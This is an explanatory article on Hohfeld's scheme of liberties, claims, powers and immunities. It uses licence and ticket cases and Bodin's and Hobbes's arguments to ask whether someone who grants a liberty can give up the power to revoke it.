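# Hohfeldian immunities and why liberties granted by a power holder lack them

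## What are a liberty, a claim, a power and an immunity in Hohfeld's scheme?

The American law professor Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld (1879–1918) divided what people loosely call "rights" into four kinds: liberties, claims, powers and immunities. A person has a liberty to do something when they have no duty not to do it. A claim is a right in the strict sense, which puts a duty on someone else. A power is an ability to change someone's legal position, and a person has an immunity when another party lacks the power to change theirs. These distinctions matter whenever one party permits another to do something, because a permission can be real and still be withdrawn later.

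Hohfeld published the scheme in the Yale Law Journal while he was teaching at Stanford. According to Schlegel (2022), in *Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld*, he was a Harvard-trained westerner who wanted to move east and eventually got to Yale, at a time when neither Stanford nor Yale had an elite law school. The article is now among the most cited in law. According to Sichelman (2021), in *Wesley Hohfeld's Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, an annotated edition, the article's readers have included Supreme Court judges and the drafters of the first Restatement of Property, an influential summary of American property law. Hohfeld wrote it for students, but both they and their professors have found it difficult ever since.

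### The trouble with the word "right"

Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, complained that lawyers reduced every legal relation to "rights" and "duties", and so used "right" for things that have little in common. He quoted an English judge, Mr Justice Cave, who had noticed that people say a man has a perfect right to fire off a gun when they mean only that he is free to do so, provided he violates nobody's rights. Such a freedom is very different from a right that a court will protect.

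The confusion could decide cases. In *Quinn v. Leathem* (1901), a union organiser, Quinn, wanted a butcher named Leathem to replace his employees with union labour. According to Schlag's *How to Do Things with Hohfeld* (2015), Quinn threatened one of Leathem's customers with a strike, the customer stopped buying, and Leathem sued for his losses. Lord Lindley reasoned that Leathem was at liberty to earn his living and to deal with anyone willing to deal with him, that this liberty was a right, and that everyone else therefore had a general duty not to prevent him from exercising it. Hohfeld objected that the duty didn't follow, because Leathem's liberty meant only that he had no duty to refrain from trading. Perhaps Quinn ought to have had a duty not to interfere, but that was a question of "justice and policy" for the judges to argue on its merits, and Lindley skipped that argument by calling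 the liberty a "right". Schlag thinks this mistake is still pervasive in legal reasoning.

### The eight positions

Hohfeld doubted that formal definitions of his basic terms would help much, so he arranged the terms in two tables, one of "correlatives" and one of "opposites", and explained them through cases. He called a liberty a "privilege", a claim a "right" and the absence of a claim a "no-right". The table below combines his two tables and defines each position, with A and B as the parties.

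| Position | Definition | Correlative (held by the other party) | Opposite (what the same party then lacks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | A has a claim when B owes A a duty to do, or not to do, something. | Duty | No-claim |
| Duty | B has a duty when B must do, or not do, something that A can demand. | Claim | Liberty |
| Liberty | A has a liberty when A owes B no duty to refrain from an act. | No-claim | Duty |
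| No-claim | B has a no-claim when B cannot demand that A refrain from the act. | Liberty | Claim |
| Power | A has a power when A can change B's legal position by a voluntary act. | Liability | Disability |
| Liability | B has a liability when B's legal position is open to change by A. | Power | Immunity |
| Immunity | B has an immunity when A cannot change B's legal position. | Disability | Liability |
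| Disability | A has a disability when A lacks the power to make the change. | Immunity | Power |

Correlatives describe the same relation from each party's side. If A has a claim that B stay off a field, then B has a duty to A to stay off. Opposites are positions that one party cannot hold at the same time about the same thing. The legal philosopher Matthew Kramer, in *The Hohfeldian Analysis of Legal and Moral Relationships*, keeps all eight positions, though he thinks the scheme needs some further logical apparatus. Elsewhere, Kramer illustrates opposites with a debt, where "Mary owes John a duty to pay £100" is the exact denial of "Mary is at liberty, as against John, not to pay it". An immunity likewise denies a liability, so one is either open to a given change, made by a given person through a given act, or immune from it.

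A liberty to enter a field is the absence of a duty to stay out, so it can coexist with a duty to go in. In Hohfeld's example, a landowner who has contracted to go onto his own land has both a liberty and a duty to enter it.

Every relation in the table also holds between two parties and concerns one act. Schlag warns that if the act or either party changes, the analysis has to start again. In one of Hohfeld's examples, X owns a salad and contracts with Y never to eat it. X then has a duty to Y not to eat it, but is at liberty to eat it as against everyone else. X also keeps his claim that Y not eat it, because Y's eating it is a different act.

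Some critics doubt that the absence of a duty or a power is a legal position. Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore make this argument about liberties, according to a reviewer in Jotwell, and critics have raised a similar doubt about immunities. Hohfeld had already encountered the objection to liberties in the work of the English jurist Frederick Pollock, and he answered that a rule permitting an act is as real as a rule forbidding one.

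### Conduct, and changes to the rules about conduct

Liberties and claims concern what people may or must do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), someone who knew every liberty and every claim about physical actions would know whether each possible action was permitted, required or forbidden. They would not know who could change those permissions and requirements, which depends on powers and immunities. The encyclopedia links powers and immunities to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's distinction between primary rules, which govern actions, and secondary rules, which govern how people introduce and change primary rules. A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck uses a power to replace the midshipman's liberty not to scrub with a duty to do so. Powers can also change other powers, as when an admiral relieves the captain of command.

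Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, write the same division in symbols, calling liberties, claims and their correlatives "static" relations and the other four "dynamic". They write a person's liberty to publish a paper as ¬Oₐ[a]¬p, which means that it is not the case that *a* ought to see to it that the paper stays unpublished. They approximate a power as ◇[a]Xφ, which means that *a* can now do something that guarantees φ will be true at the next moment, where φ may itself be a statement about who owes what to whom. The X, for "next", is needed because in their model nothing anyone does at a given moment can change what people ought to do at that same moment, so using a power changes duties only from the next moment on. Revocation, the act by which someone who granted a liberty ends it for the future, has this form.

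### The salad, the landowner and the sheriff

Hohfeld took the example of a shrimp salad from a textbook by his colleague John Chipman Gray, who wrote that he had a right to eat shrimp salad he had paid for. Hohfeld divided this "right" into Gray's liberties to eat the salad and his claims that other people not interfere. To show that someone can have the liberties without the claims, he imagined that A, B, C and D own the salad and give X licence to eat it if he can, but do not agree to leave him alone. X then wrongs none of them by eating the salad, and A does not wrong X by gripping the dish so hard that X cannot reach the food.

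X has a liberty to eat the salad but no accompanying claim. Most people expect more from a permission, but the liberty is still worth something, because without the licence X would have had a duty to leave the salad alone. For Hohfeld, "licence" strictly means the owners' words and actions that create the liberty, and lawyers cause confusion when they use it for the liberty itself.

Hohfeld used land to illustrate immunities. X, a landowner, has the power to transfer his title to Y or to any other ordinary buyer. Y has no power to transfer X's title, either to himself or to a third person, so X has an immunity against Y. X has the same immunity against nearly everyone else, which is why Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2026), in *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It*, describe an owner's immunity as a series of identical relations, one with each person who cannot sell the land.

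A writ of execution is a court's order to sell a debtor's property so that a creditor gets paid. Until a court issues one, a sheriff, like Y, has no power to sell X's land, and X has an immunity against him. Once the sheriff has the writ, he has a power of sale and X has a liability. If the law exempts some parcels from such sales, X has an immunity as to those parcels and a liability as to the rest. X can also create a liability for himself by appointing an agent to sell the land.

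In the sheriff's case, X may still walk his fields between the writ and the sale, and strangers must still keep off them. He can therefore lose his immunity while keeping all his liberties and claims, and somebody watching the farm would see no difference until the sale.

The distinction also mattered in practice. American companies had spent a century litigating over tax exemptions, which Hohfeld counted as immunities from the power to tax. In one of those cases, *Phoenix Insurance Co. v. Tennessee*, the state had given one company all the "rights, privileges, and immunities" of another but left the word "immunities" out of the next grant, and the Supreme Court treated the omission as significant.

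Despite their names, a liability is not always a burden and an immunity is not always a benefit. Hohfeld noted that the owner of a watch can abandon it, so everyone else is liable to gain the liberty of picking it up. And if a city council has no power to award someone a pension, that person is immune from being given one, an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Hart. Whether an immunity is worth having depends on what the other party could otherwise do.

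### Legal power and physical power

Hohfeld thought that borrowing the word "power" from the physical world had caused confusion. He distinguished three things involved when an owner sells property: the legal power to pass the title, the physical power to do what the sale requires, such as signing the deed, and the liberty to do those acts. Suppose X has promised Y by contract that he will not sell his land to Z. X still has the legal power to sell to Z and the physical power to sign the deed, but he no longer has the liberty, as against Y, to do so. If he signs anyway, he breaches his duty to Y, but the breach does not in itself stop the title from passing.

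So a person may have a power that it would be wrong to use. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025), a paper on a formal language for legal rules called eFLINT, distinguishes what an actor physically can do, what the actor is permitted to do, and what power the actor has to change the norms. On this account, an actor who lacks permission to use a power may still have it.

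A person can also be physically able to hand over property without having the legal power to transfer ownership. A thief can carry off X's watch and give it to a friend, but ordinarily X still owns it. Rong and Ding admit that their formula for power blurs this distinction, because the "can" in it is a physical one. They offer a second formula, on which having a legal power means only that *if* a person performs a certain act, a certain legal change follows. Whether the person can perform the act is a separate question.

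### A newspaper, a grantor and a holder

A single case can include all eight positions. Suppose that nobody in a territory may publish a newspaper without permission from the ruler, G (the grantor). G permits H (the holder) to publish one and undertakes not to obstruct its printing or sale while the permission stands. R is a rival publisher with no public office.

| Position | Who holds it | What it amounts to |
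|---|---|---|
| Liberty | H, as against G | H has no duty to G to refrain from publishing. |
| No-claim | G, as against H | G cannot demand that H refrain while the permission stands. |
| Claim | H, as against G | H can demand that G not obstruct the paper while the permission stands. |
| Duty | G, towards H | G must not obstruct it during that time. |
| Power | G, over H | G can revoke the permission and so put H back under a duty not to publish. |
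| Liability | H, as against G | H is open to losing the liberty in this way. |
| Immunity | H, as against R | R cannot revoke H's permission, however much R would like to. |
| Disability | R, as against H | R lacks the power to revoke. |

H's claim and G's duty come from G's extra undertaking. If G had only given permission, as the owners of the salad did, H would have had the liberty but no claim against G. The undertaking makes H's liberty secure in exercise, meaning that G has a duty not to obstruct its use while the liberty lasts.

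H has an immunity against R but not against G, because an immunity against G would require G to lack the power to revoke the permission, and G has that power. G's duty not to obstruct H does not remove the power, because obstructing a newspaper and revoking the permission to publish it are different acts. G breaks a duty to H if its officers stop the presses while the permission is in force, but not if G revokes the permission first.

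## What does a person hold when someone grants a liberty, and what does a promise not to revoke it add?

A publisher in H's position would naturally also ask G to promise never to revoke the permission. The promise would be worth having, but it would only give H a second claim against G, not the immunity H lacks. A claim that G not revoke has the same practical effect as an immunity from revocation as long as G keeps the promise. The two differ when G revokes anyway, and English, American and Australian judges have argued over that situation since the 1840s, mostly in cases about spectators who bought a ticket and then had to leave before the end.

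### Five steps from permission to immunity

Suppose G builds up the grant in steps, starting with a bare liberty, and tells H, "You may publish." H no longer has a duty to G to refrain, so G can't treat as an offence any issue H published while the permission stood. But H gains nothing else. G may still buy up all the newsprint in the territory, just as the owners in the shrimp salad example could keep hold of the dish, and may revoke the permission at any time.

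Next, G gives H claims against third parties by ordering everyone else to leave the printing works alone. If R, the rival publisher, breaks in and scatters the type, R now wrongs H. These claims go only as far as the order does, so R may still sell a better paper at half the price. In most countries H would have many such claims without G's order, because the general law forbids burglary. But G can still obstruct the paper and revoke the permission. If R's duty comes from G's order, G can cancel that too, so H's claims against R are as revocable as the liberty.

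In the third step, G undertakes not to obstruct the paper, which makes H's liberty secure in exercise against G as well as against R. G can still revoke the liberty and then stop the presses, so how much the undertaking protects H depends on what revocation involves. If G has to publish a decree and wait a month, H can print undisturbed for that month and has some time to object. If G can revoke the liberty by spoken word, the officers can announce the revocation when they arrive to stop the presses, and H gets no warning.

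G then promises not to revoke. H gains a claim that G not revoke, and G takes on the matching duty, but G still has the power to revoke. If G breaks the promise, G wrongs H and owes whatever remedy the law prescribes, which may be money. H still has to stop publishing, because the revocation has ended the permission.

At the last step G no longer has the power to revoke, and H has an immunity. If G announces that the permission is over, nobody's legal position changes, and H can go on publishing without breaking any duty. G may still be physically able to wreck the presses, but officers who did so would break G's duty not to obstruct the paper, and no prior announcement could make their conduct lawful.

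G's promise not to revoke resembles the contract of Hohfeld's landowner, who owed Y a duty not to sell to Z but kept the power to do so. That contract makes sense only if the landowner can sell to Z, since Y would have no reason to seek the same promise from a stranger with no power over the land. A promise not to revoke likewise suggests that the person making it still has the power to revoke.

In Rong and Ding's notation, G's power to revoke is roughly ◇[G]Xφ, where φ stands for "H ought not to publish". A promise not to revoke leaves this formula true and adds a separate statement that G ought not to bring φ about. An immunity for H would be the formula's negation, ¬◇[G]Xφ.

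### Security without immunity, and immunity without security

A liberty can be secure in exercise without being immune from revocation, or immune without being secure, even though the order of the steps might suggest that security has to come first.

| | The other party can revoke the liberty | The other party cannot revoke the liberty |
|---|---|---|
| The other party may obstruct its use | The owners of a salad let X eat it if he can. They may hold on to the dish, and they may withdraw the permission. | A passer-by on a public road watches a horse race over the fence. The racecourse owner cannot forbid this but may build a higher fence. |
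| The other party must not obstruct its use | A dying man gives away his watch. While the gift stands he must leave the new owner alone, but he may take the gift back before he dies. | A landowner grants a neighbour a permanent right of way by deed. The landowner may neither block the path nor cancel the right. |

The racecourse owner has no power to put a passer-by outside the fence under a duty to look away, even though the passer-by has paid nothing. A spectator inside has a better view, and the staff must let him enjoy it while his permission lasts, but judges have disagreed about whether the owner can end that permission before the last race.

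Hohfeld's example of a power to revoke is the dying man's gift, which lawyers call a gift *causa mortis*, or a gift made in expectation of death. In *Emery v. Clough* (1885), which Hohfeld quotes, a New Hampshire judge explained that the recipient owns the thing as soon as the donor delivers it, but that the donor can take the title back for as long as he lives. When the donor dies, that power ends and the recipient gains an immunity without doing anything. The recipient still has the same watch, the same liberty to wear it and the same claims against thieves. The immunity is incomplete, because the donor's creditors can still reach the gift.

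### Offers that the maker cannot withdraw

If a promise not to use a power leaves the power in place, people may never be able to give up a power of revocation by agreement. Christopher Columbus Langdell, the nineteenth-century dean of Harvard Law School, doubted that someone who offers to make a contract could give up the power to revoke the offer this way.

Suppose A writes to B offering to sell a piece of land called Whiteacre for $10,000. On Hohfeld's analysis, the letter gives B a power, because B can bind them both to a sale by posting an acceptance. If the land is worth $15,000, that power is worth about $5,000 to B. A has a liability, but can end it by revoking the offer before B accepts.

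Suppose A also promises, in a binding agreement, to keep the offer open for a month. Langdell thought A could still revoke the offer and B could then claim only damages. He argued that a contract requires both parties to be willing when they make it, so an offer that its maker had no power to revoke was "a legal impossibility". He also argued that if the promise did make the offer irrevocable, the promise would be a contract that nobody could break, which he thought equally impossible.

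Hohfeld replied that Langdell had confused the offer with its legal effect. The offer is a series of physical and mental events that ends once B has received the letter. What "remains open" afterwards is B's power and A's liability, and those can continue whether or not A still wants to sell. The law can therefore provide that A has no power to end the liability before the month is up, if B paid for the option or A gave it under seal. Courts already treated paid options this way. In *W. G. Reese Co. v. House* (1912), a California judge said that the giver of a paid option cannot withdraw it during the agreed period, while the giver of an unpaid one can withdraw it at any time before acceptance, even within that period.

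Langdell's point about unbreakable contracts is partly right. A cannot break an irrevocable option by revoking it, because the attempt has no effect. But the option protects B only against revocation. Once B accepts, there is a contract of sale, which A can break by refusing to hand over the deed.

The sentence "I will keep this offer open for a month" may therefore either give A a duty not to revoke or remove A's power to revoke, depending on the rules of contract law. Any document that calls a licence "irrevocable" has the same ambiguity, whether the licence is to cross a field or to use an AI model.

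Hohfeld found other private arrangements that place one party under a disability. On his reading of the cases, someone who buys goods by instalments and has paid all but the last can become the owner by offering the final payment, even if the seller objects. Similarly, when a seller of land leaves the signed deed with a third party until the buyer has met certain conditions, the seller cannot stop the buyer from meeting them and taking the title. But Hohfeld added that the seller might still defeat the buyer's power by dealing with a purchaser who knew nothing of the arrangement. A grantor who has lost the power to revoke may thus have another power that leads to the same result, because an immunity protects its holder only against the acts it covers.

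He also described a position between a revocable offer and an option. Any traveller who applied properly and offered payment could put an innkeeper under a duty to take him in. The innkeeper could not end this liability by announcing a change of mind, as the maker of an ordinary offer could, but he could end it by going out of business. A ruler who could silence H only by closing every newspaper in the territory, including the ruler's own, would be in much the same position. H would have no immunity, but the ruler would have a strong reason not to use the power.

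### Spectators whom the owner told to leave

A ticket to a racecourse is a licence to be on someone else's land, and an owner who sells one is normally understood to promise that the buyer may stay for the races. For a long time the leading English case was *Wood v Leadbitter* (1845), whose judgment appears in legalguide.ie's *Licences General*. Wood had a guinea ticket to the grandstand and enclosure at Doncaster for all four days of the 1843 races. During the races, the steward, Lord Eglintoun, ordered him to leave over alleged earlier misconduct connected with racing. Wood refused, so Leadbitter, a police officer acting on Eglintoun's orders, took him by the arm and forced him out. Nobody returned the guinea. Wood sued Leadbitter for assault and false imprisonment.

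The Court of Exchequer assumed that Wood had behaved properly and that Eglintoun had authorised the sale of the ticket, but it upheld the jury's verdict for Leadbitter. Baron Alderson, who delivered the judgment, reasoned that a mere licence makes lawful an act that would otherwise be unlawful, and transfers no property. The owner can revoke it even if he gave it under seal or was paid for it. Once Eglintoun had told Wood to leave and allowed him a reasonable time to do so, Wood no longer had permission to be there, and Leadbitter could use moderate force to remove him. The court did not decide whether Wood could sue somebody for breach of contract. So Wood may have had a claim that Eglintoun not revoke the licence, but he had no immunity against revocation.

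Alderson accepted that a licence is irrevocable when it accompanies a grant of property. He borrowed an older example from Chief Justice Vaughan, in which permission to hunt in a man's park is a mere licence, but permission to hunt and carry off the deer includes a grant of the deer. He put a recent dispute over hay in the same class. A landlord had seized a tenant's hay for unpaid rent and sold it, and the tenant agreed that the buyer could collect it from the land until Lady Day, in late March. The tenant then locked the field, and the buyer broke open the gate. The buyer won because the hay was his and the tenant could not revoke the permission to fetch it.

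Wood's lawyers had relied on *Tayler v Waters* (1817), a case about a silver ticket to the London Opera House. The holder bought the ticket in 1799, and the management admitted him until 1814, when a doorkeeper turned him away. The judges held that his licence was irrevocable. Alderson thought they had overlooked the rule that only a deed, a document under seal, can create a lasting right over someone else's land. Hohfeld thought the court had partly confused the licence with the liberty it created. He also quoted a later New York judge, who said that no period of continuous enjoyment turns a licence into an interest in the land. On that view, fifteen years of admission would not have given the ticket holder an immunity. In 1917 Hohfeld published an article on mistakes of this kind, *Faulty Analysis in Easement and License Cases*. An easement is a lasting right over another person's land,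 such as a right of way.

A cinema company later relied on Wood's defeat in *Hurst v Picture Theatres Ltd* (1915), but lost in the Court of Appeal. Hurst had bought a sixpenny seat, but the staff believed he had got in without paying. When he refused to leave, the doorkeeper lifted him out of his seat, and Hurst then walked out quietly. A jury found that he had paid and awarded him £150 for the assault.

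The company argued on appeal that even a customer who had paid held only a revocable licence. Two of the three judges disagreed. Lord Justice Buckley observed that, if the company were right, a theatre could sell a seat to one man, revoke his licence after the first act, and resell the seat to a second man and then a third in the same way. He gave two grounds for his decision. First, the ticket granted Hurst a right to see the film, so his licence accompanied a grant, like the licence to carry off the deer. Second, the company had agreed, in return for payment, not to revoke the licence until the film was over, and a court could enforce this agreement.

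The second ground depended on a change in the English courts. When Wood lost his case, the common-law courts, which mostly awarded money, were separate from the courts of equity, which could order people to keep certain kinds of agreement. The Judicature Acts of the 1870s required every court to apply the rules of equity too. Buckley therefore thought that *Wood v Leadbitter* no longer governed a case like Hurst's.

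The size of Hurst's award matters as much as the reasoning behind it. If the company had ended his licence, even wrongfully, he would have been a trespasser with a claim for breach of contract, worth perhaps the sixpence he had paid. He could recover damages for assault only if he was still entitled to his seat when the doorkeeper took hold of him, which means the attempt to revoke his licence had failed. In effect, Hurst had an immunity until the end of the film.

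In the High Court of Australia's *Cowell v The Rosehill Racecourse Company Limited* (1937), four of the five judges reached the opposite conclusion. Albert Cowell had paid four shillings to watch the races, and he claimed £5,000 for assault after the company's staff forcibly removed him. The company argued that he would lose even if all his allegations were true, including that it had expressly promised not to revoke his licence during the meeting. The judges therefore had to say exactly what such a promise adds to a licence.

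Chief Justice Latham thought the promise added a right to damages. If the company had revoked the licence effectively, "though wrongfully", Cowell had become a trespasser, and the staff could remove him. Latham also rejected the idea that a right to see a spectacle is a kind of property. Fifty thousand people who pay to watch a football match, he wrote, do not obtain fifty thousand interests in the ground. He compared Cowell to an employee dismissed in breach of contract, who can claim damages but has no right to remain on the premises.

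Justice Dixon added that damages for breach of contract would not cover the assault. Cowell had a duty to leave once the company withdrew his licence, and the staff used force because he stayed. Dixon did not rule out damages above the price of admission, but on his view a racecourse could usually expel a customer quite cheaply.

American courts had mostly taken the same view. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court in 1913 that a contract "binds the person of the maker" but does not by itself create an interest in the property concerned. Dixon also cited *Burton v. Scherpf* (1861), a Massachusetts case in which the organisers of a public concert forcibly ejected a Black ticket holder because of his colour. The court held that they had validly revoked his licence, so he could not recover for the assault, though he might have a claim for breach of contract.

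Justice Evatt, dissenting in Cowell's case, argued that a court of equity should restrain an owner from revoking a licence after promising not to, and that an owner should not get a better legal position merely by acting before the customer could reach a court. This is persuasive if a court would have intervened given enough time, but the majority denied that it would. They said that equity had never compelled anyone to perform a contract to provide entertainment, so in their view Cowell would not have got an injunction even with more time. All five judges agreed that the company had the power at common law to revoke the licence despite its promise, but they disagreed about whether equity took away the benefit of using that power.

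Latham also gave a practical reason for leaving the power with the owner. If a hall becomes dangerously overcrowded through nobody's fault, somebody has to be able to tell people to leave, and an owner whose customers all had immunities would risk a lawsuit from each person removed. Every ticket could be read as containing an implied exception for emergencies, but Latham doubted that courts could work out its terms, such as why one customer should have to leave and not another. His example is a fair argument for exceptions, but it gives little support for letting an owner eject a well-behaved spectator for no reason.

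Ten years later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a much longer licence in *Winter Garden Theatre (London) Ltd v Millennium Productions Ltd* (1947). Millennium had permission to stage plays at a London theatre for six months, with an option to renew, and could then continue for £300 a week. The contract set the notice Millennium had to give to leave, but it had no express term on whether the theatre's owner could end the arrangement. In September 1945 the owner gave a month's notice. Millennium had engaged performers until January, and it argued that the owner could not revoke the licence unless Millennium broke the contract.

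The Lords decided for the owner, holding that the licence was not perpetual. Where a contract does not deal with revocation, the owner can revoke on notice that is reasonable in the circumstances, and Millennium had not shown that it had too little time to pack up. Lord Porter contrasted a licence for a limited purpose, which might well last until that purpose was complete, with a licence in general terms that nobody could ever end.

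Viscount Simon put theatre tickets in the first group. In the extract published by legalguide.ie, he approved the decision in Hurst's favour and said that courts should no longer treat *Wood v Leadbitter* as an authority. He said that an owner who sells a ticket for a particular event cannot turn out a well-behaved customer halfway through and leave him to sue for the price. Even a bare liberty can briefly outlast its revocation. In Simon's example, an owner lets someone cross a field for nothing, then revokes the permission when that person is halfway across. The walker does not become a trespasser before getting off the land, but he may not come back.

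On Simon's account, a ticket holder has something close to an immunity, but it lasts only until the event is over and the spectators have had time to leave, and it depends on good behaviour. Millennium had asked for an immunity with no end date, and the Lords were unwilling to read one into a contract that did not mention it.

### How an injunction brings a promise close to an immunity

An injunction is a court's order to do something or, more often, not to do it, and a person who disobeys one risks punishment for contempt of court. Whether a court will grant one affects how much a promise not to revoke is worth. If damages are the only remedy, the grantor can treat them as a price and revoke whenever getting rid of the holder is worth more. For example, if G is a ruler facing an embarrassing story, G might gladly pay H a year's profits in damages. An injunction removes this choice, because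 the court orders G to keep the promise.

In *Hurst v Picture Theatres Ltd*, Buckley relied on *Frogley v. Earl of Lovelace* (1859). The earl had leased land to Frogley for twenty-one years and agreed in writing that Frogley should have the exclusive right to shoot game there and on some neighbouring land. The agreement was not under seal, so a court of common law would have let the earl revoke it, and he gave notice revoking it. A court of equity granted Frogley an injunction until the earl executed a proper deed. The deed would give Frogley an interest that the earl could not revoke, and until then the injunction gave him much the same protection.

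A holder with an immunity still loses nothing when the grantor announces a revocation, because the announcement has no effect, whereas a holder with only a promise may have to ask a court for help. The court may refuse if it thinks money would be an adequate remedy, and it may also attach conditions to any order it makes. Latham pointed out in the High Court of Australia that any order in favour of a racegoer would at least have required him to behave himself. For some promises, including an employer's promise to keep a worker on, he thought damages were the only remedy.

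The holder also needs time to get an injunction, and nobody can obtain one during a two-hour film. In Hurst's case, English judges asked afterwards whether a court would have forbidden the revocation, and treated it as ineffective if so. Lord Uthwatt similarly thought, in the Winter Garden case, that a licensee who refuses to accept a wrongful revocation deserves an injunction as much as one who has never received a notice. Where courts reason this way, a promise not to revoke works almost like an immunity, even though it began as a duty.

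When there is more time, a court can give the holder what was promised. In April 1979, Great Yarmouth's council agreed to let the National Front, a far-right party, use a seaside pavilion for a two-day conference in October. After elections in May changed the balance of power on the council, the new administration revoked the licence. In *Verrall v Great Yarmouth Borough Council* (1980), the Court of Appeal held that the party was entitled to specific performance, an order requiring the council to carry out the contract. Lord Justice Roskill said courts had a duty to protect a licence by such an order where appropriate, and the court was willing to do so even though the party had not yet entered the building.

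The council resembles G more closely than a racecourse does. It was a public authority, and its new leaders wanted to revoke a permission that their predecessors had given to people the new leaders opposed. They could not, because a court had the authority to hold the council to the contract.

The value to H of G's promise not to revoke a permission depends on whether a court can enforce the promise against G. Suppose that G breaks the promise by revoking H's permission to publish a newspaper, and H obtains an injunction. If G's officers obey the judge, the newspaper keeps appearing, and the promise has protected H almost as well as an immunity would. If G can dismiss the judge or tell the officers to ignore the order, G can stop the newspaper even though H still has a good claim. If no court has authority over G, nobody can issue the order, and H has to rely on G's willingness to keep its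 word.

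## Can a holder of supreme power give up the power to revoke?

A ruler, G, who makes the territory's law and has no court above it could go further than promising not to revoke H's permission. It could decree that it no longer has the power to revoke it. If the decree worked, H would have an immunity. But G could presumably repeal the decree like any other and then revoke the permission. The French jurist Jean Bodin, in *The six books of a common-weale* (1576), and the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Of Civil Laws*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), both argued that a supreme lawmaker can't bind itself by law.

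### The argument from self-release

According to *Sovereignty, Theory of*, an encyclopedia entry, the modern concept of sovereignty owes more to Bodin than to any other early modern theorist. He took the mark of a sovereign to be the ability to make law without anyone else's consent. A man can receive a law from someone else, Bodin argued, but he can't give one to himself, because no obligation can rest on the mere will of the person who undertakes it. Hobbes added that a sovereign who finds a law troublesome can simply repeal it. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

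1. Only the sovereign can make or repeal law.
2. So any law that restricts the sovereign is one that the sovereign has made or has chosen to keep.
3. Whoever can impose a restriction on himself can also lift it.
4. So the sovereign can lift any legal restriction on itself whenever it likes.
5. Anyone who can be free whenever he likes is free already.
6. So the law does not bind the sovereign, because, in Hobbes's words, "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound".

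Step 5 is doubtful. Bodin himself held that a prince who departs from a law he has sworn to keep must do so in express words, not by a vague or general repeal. Until G expressly repeals the law, it still stands, and officers who stop H's presses break it. But H's immunity fails at step 4, because if G can lift the restriction at all, H's liberty lasts only as long as G chooses to keep the restriction.

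Step 3 holds only for restrictions that a person owes to himself. If G makes an agreement with H, only H can release G from it. Bodin therefore distinguished a prince's laws, which he can change alone, from his contracts, which bind him as they would a private person. The kings of Aragon, for example, had sworn never to alter the coinage in return for a tax that their better-off subjects paid every seven years. When King Alfonso altered the coinage for profit, the estates complained that he had broken the promise. Bodin thought such a promise bound a king, but only while the bargain behind it lasted.

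Hobbes had less faith in agreements of this kind. In *Of Common-Wealth*, the second part of *Leviathan*, he wrote that if subjects accuse their sovereign of breaking a covenant and the sovereign denies it, there is no judge to decide between them, and the dispute "returns therefore to the Sword again". Even if Bodin is right, a contract gives H only a claim that G not revoke.

The argument's first premise is close to a definition, which makes it hard to refute with examples. When the future Henry III of France became king of Poland, he swore to keep the liberties that earlier kings had granted and accepted that his subjects would owe him no obedience if he broke the oath. Bodin said that the oath suited a lesser prince, and didn't treat it as a case of a sovereign who had bound himself. The argument therefore shows at most that G can't give H an immunity and remain sovereign in Bodin's sense.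 G might still be able to give up sovereignty, in whole or in part.

Bodin also thought that a king's grants, even those described as "perpetual", lapsed when he died unless his successor confirmed them. H's liberty could then end without anyone revoking it. Bodin made an exception for grants to corporations by an aristocracy or a popular state. Those grants lasted as long as that form of government did.

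### Promises to oneself

Bodin compared a prince's oath to keep his own laws with an oath a man swears to himself. Promises to oneself are puzzling because the person who receives a promise can usually waive it. If Ann promises Ben that she will help him move house, Ben can let her off. If Ann promises herself that she will give up smoking, she both makes and receives the promise, so it seems she can let herself off whenever she wants a cigarette.

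One reply is that a duty can exist even though someone is free to end it. Ann owes Ben money until he forgives the debt, even if he could forgive it at any moment. Similarly, Ann breaks her promise if she lights a cigarette without first deciding to give the promise up. This reply answers step 5 well but doesn't address step 4. It would help H only if releasing itself had a drawback for G, such as having to make an embarrassing public announcement.

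Another reply treats Ann at different times as if she were different people. The older Ann, whose lungs are at stake, has a claim that tonight's Ann can't waive for her. This idea is awkward when applied to governments. A new ruler really is a different person from the last one, so the new ruler didn't impose the old ruler's laws on himself. If he can repeal them, it must be because he inherited the same lawmaking power, not because nobody can be bound to himself.

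One could also deny that people can waive every claim they have. Many people believe that nobody can validly consent to slavery, for example, and Ann might likewise be unable to waive her claim against herself. But something has to make a claim impossible to waive. For G, that would have to be a rule that G can't change, and the first premise excludes any such rule of human law. Bodin believed that the laws of God and nature bound every prince, but H could not take G to court under them.

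### Two kinds of omnipotence

The puzzle resembles the old question of whether God could make a stone too heavy for God to lift. *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* raises the same problem about the power to amend a constitution. If a supreme power can't bind itself, there is already something it can't do, and if it can, its power will be limited once it does so.

H. L. A. Hart answered this question in *The Concept of Law* (1961) by distinguishing two kinds of omnipotence, developing an idea of the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Peter Suber explains the distinction in *Self-Application*, a chapter of his 1990 book on constitutional amendment. A parliament with "continuing" omnipotence can make any law at any time, except one that would permanently limit this power. A parliament with "self-embracing" omnipotence can make that law too, but has less power afterwards. No parliament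 can be free to make any law and also be guaranteed to keep that freedom forever.

Suber finds the self-embracing kind in Shakespeare's *Richard II*, where the king insists that nobody has deposed him and that he is giving away the crown with his own hands. In a later chapter, *Conclusions and Explorations*, Suber applies the distinction to proposals to abolish the House of Lords. The Lords are one house of Parliament, so on the view he describes they would have to agree to their own abolition. Their agreement could be irrevocable only if Parliament's power were self-embracing.

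Hart's distinction weakens Bodin and Hobbes's argument, because their conclusion holds only for a sovereign whose power is continuing. Hobbes reasoned that a sovereign can always repeal its own laws, but this is true only if no earlier law has taken away the power to repeal. If G's power is self-embracing, G can make H's liberty irrevocable, and a later repeal would have no effect. Which kind of power G has depends on the rules of G's legal system, and ultimately on what officials accept as law, so logic alone can't settle the question.

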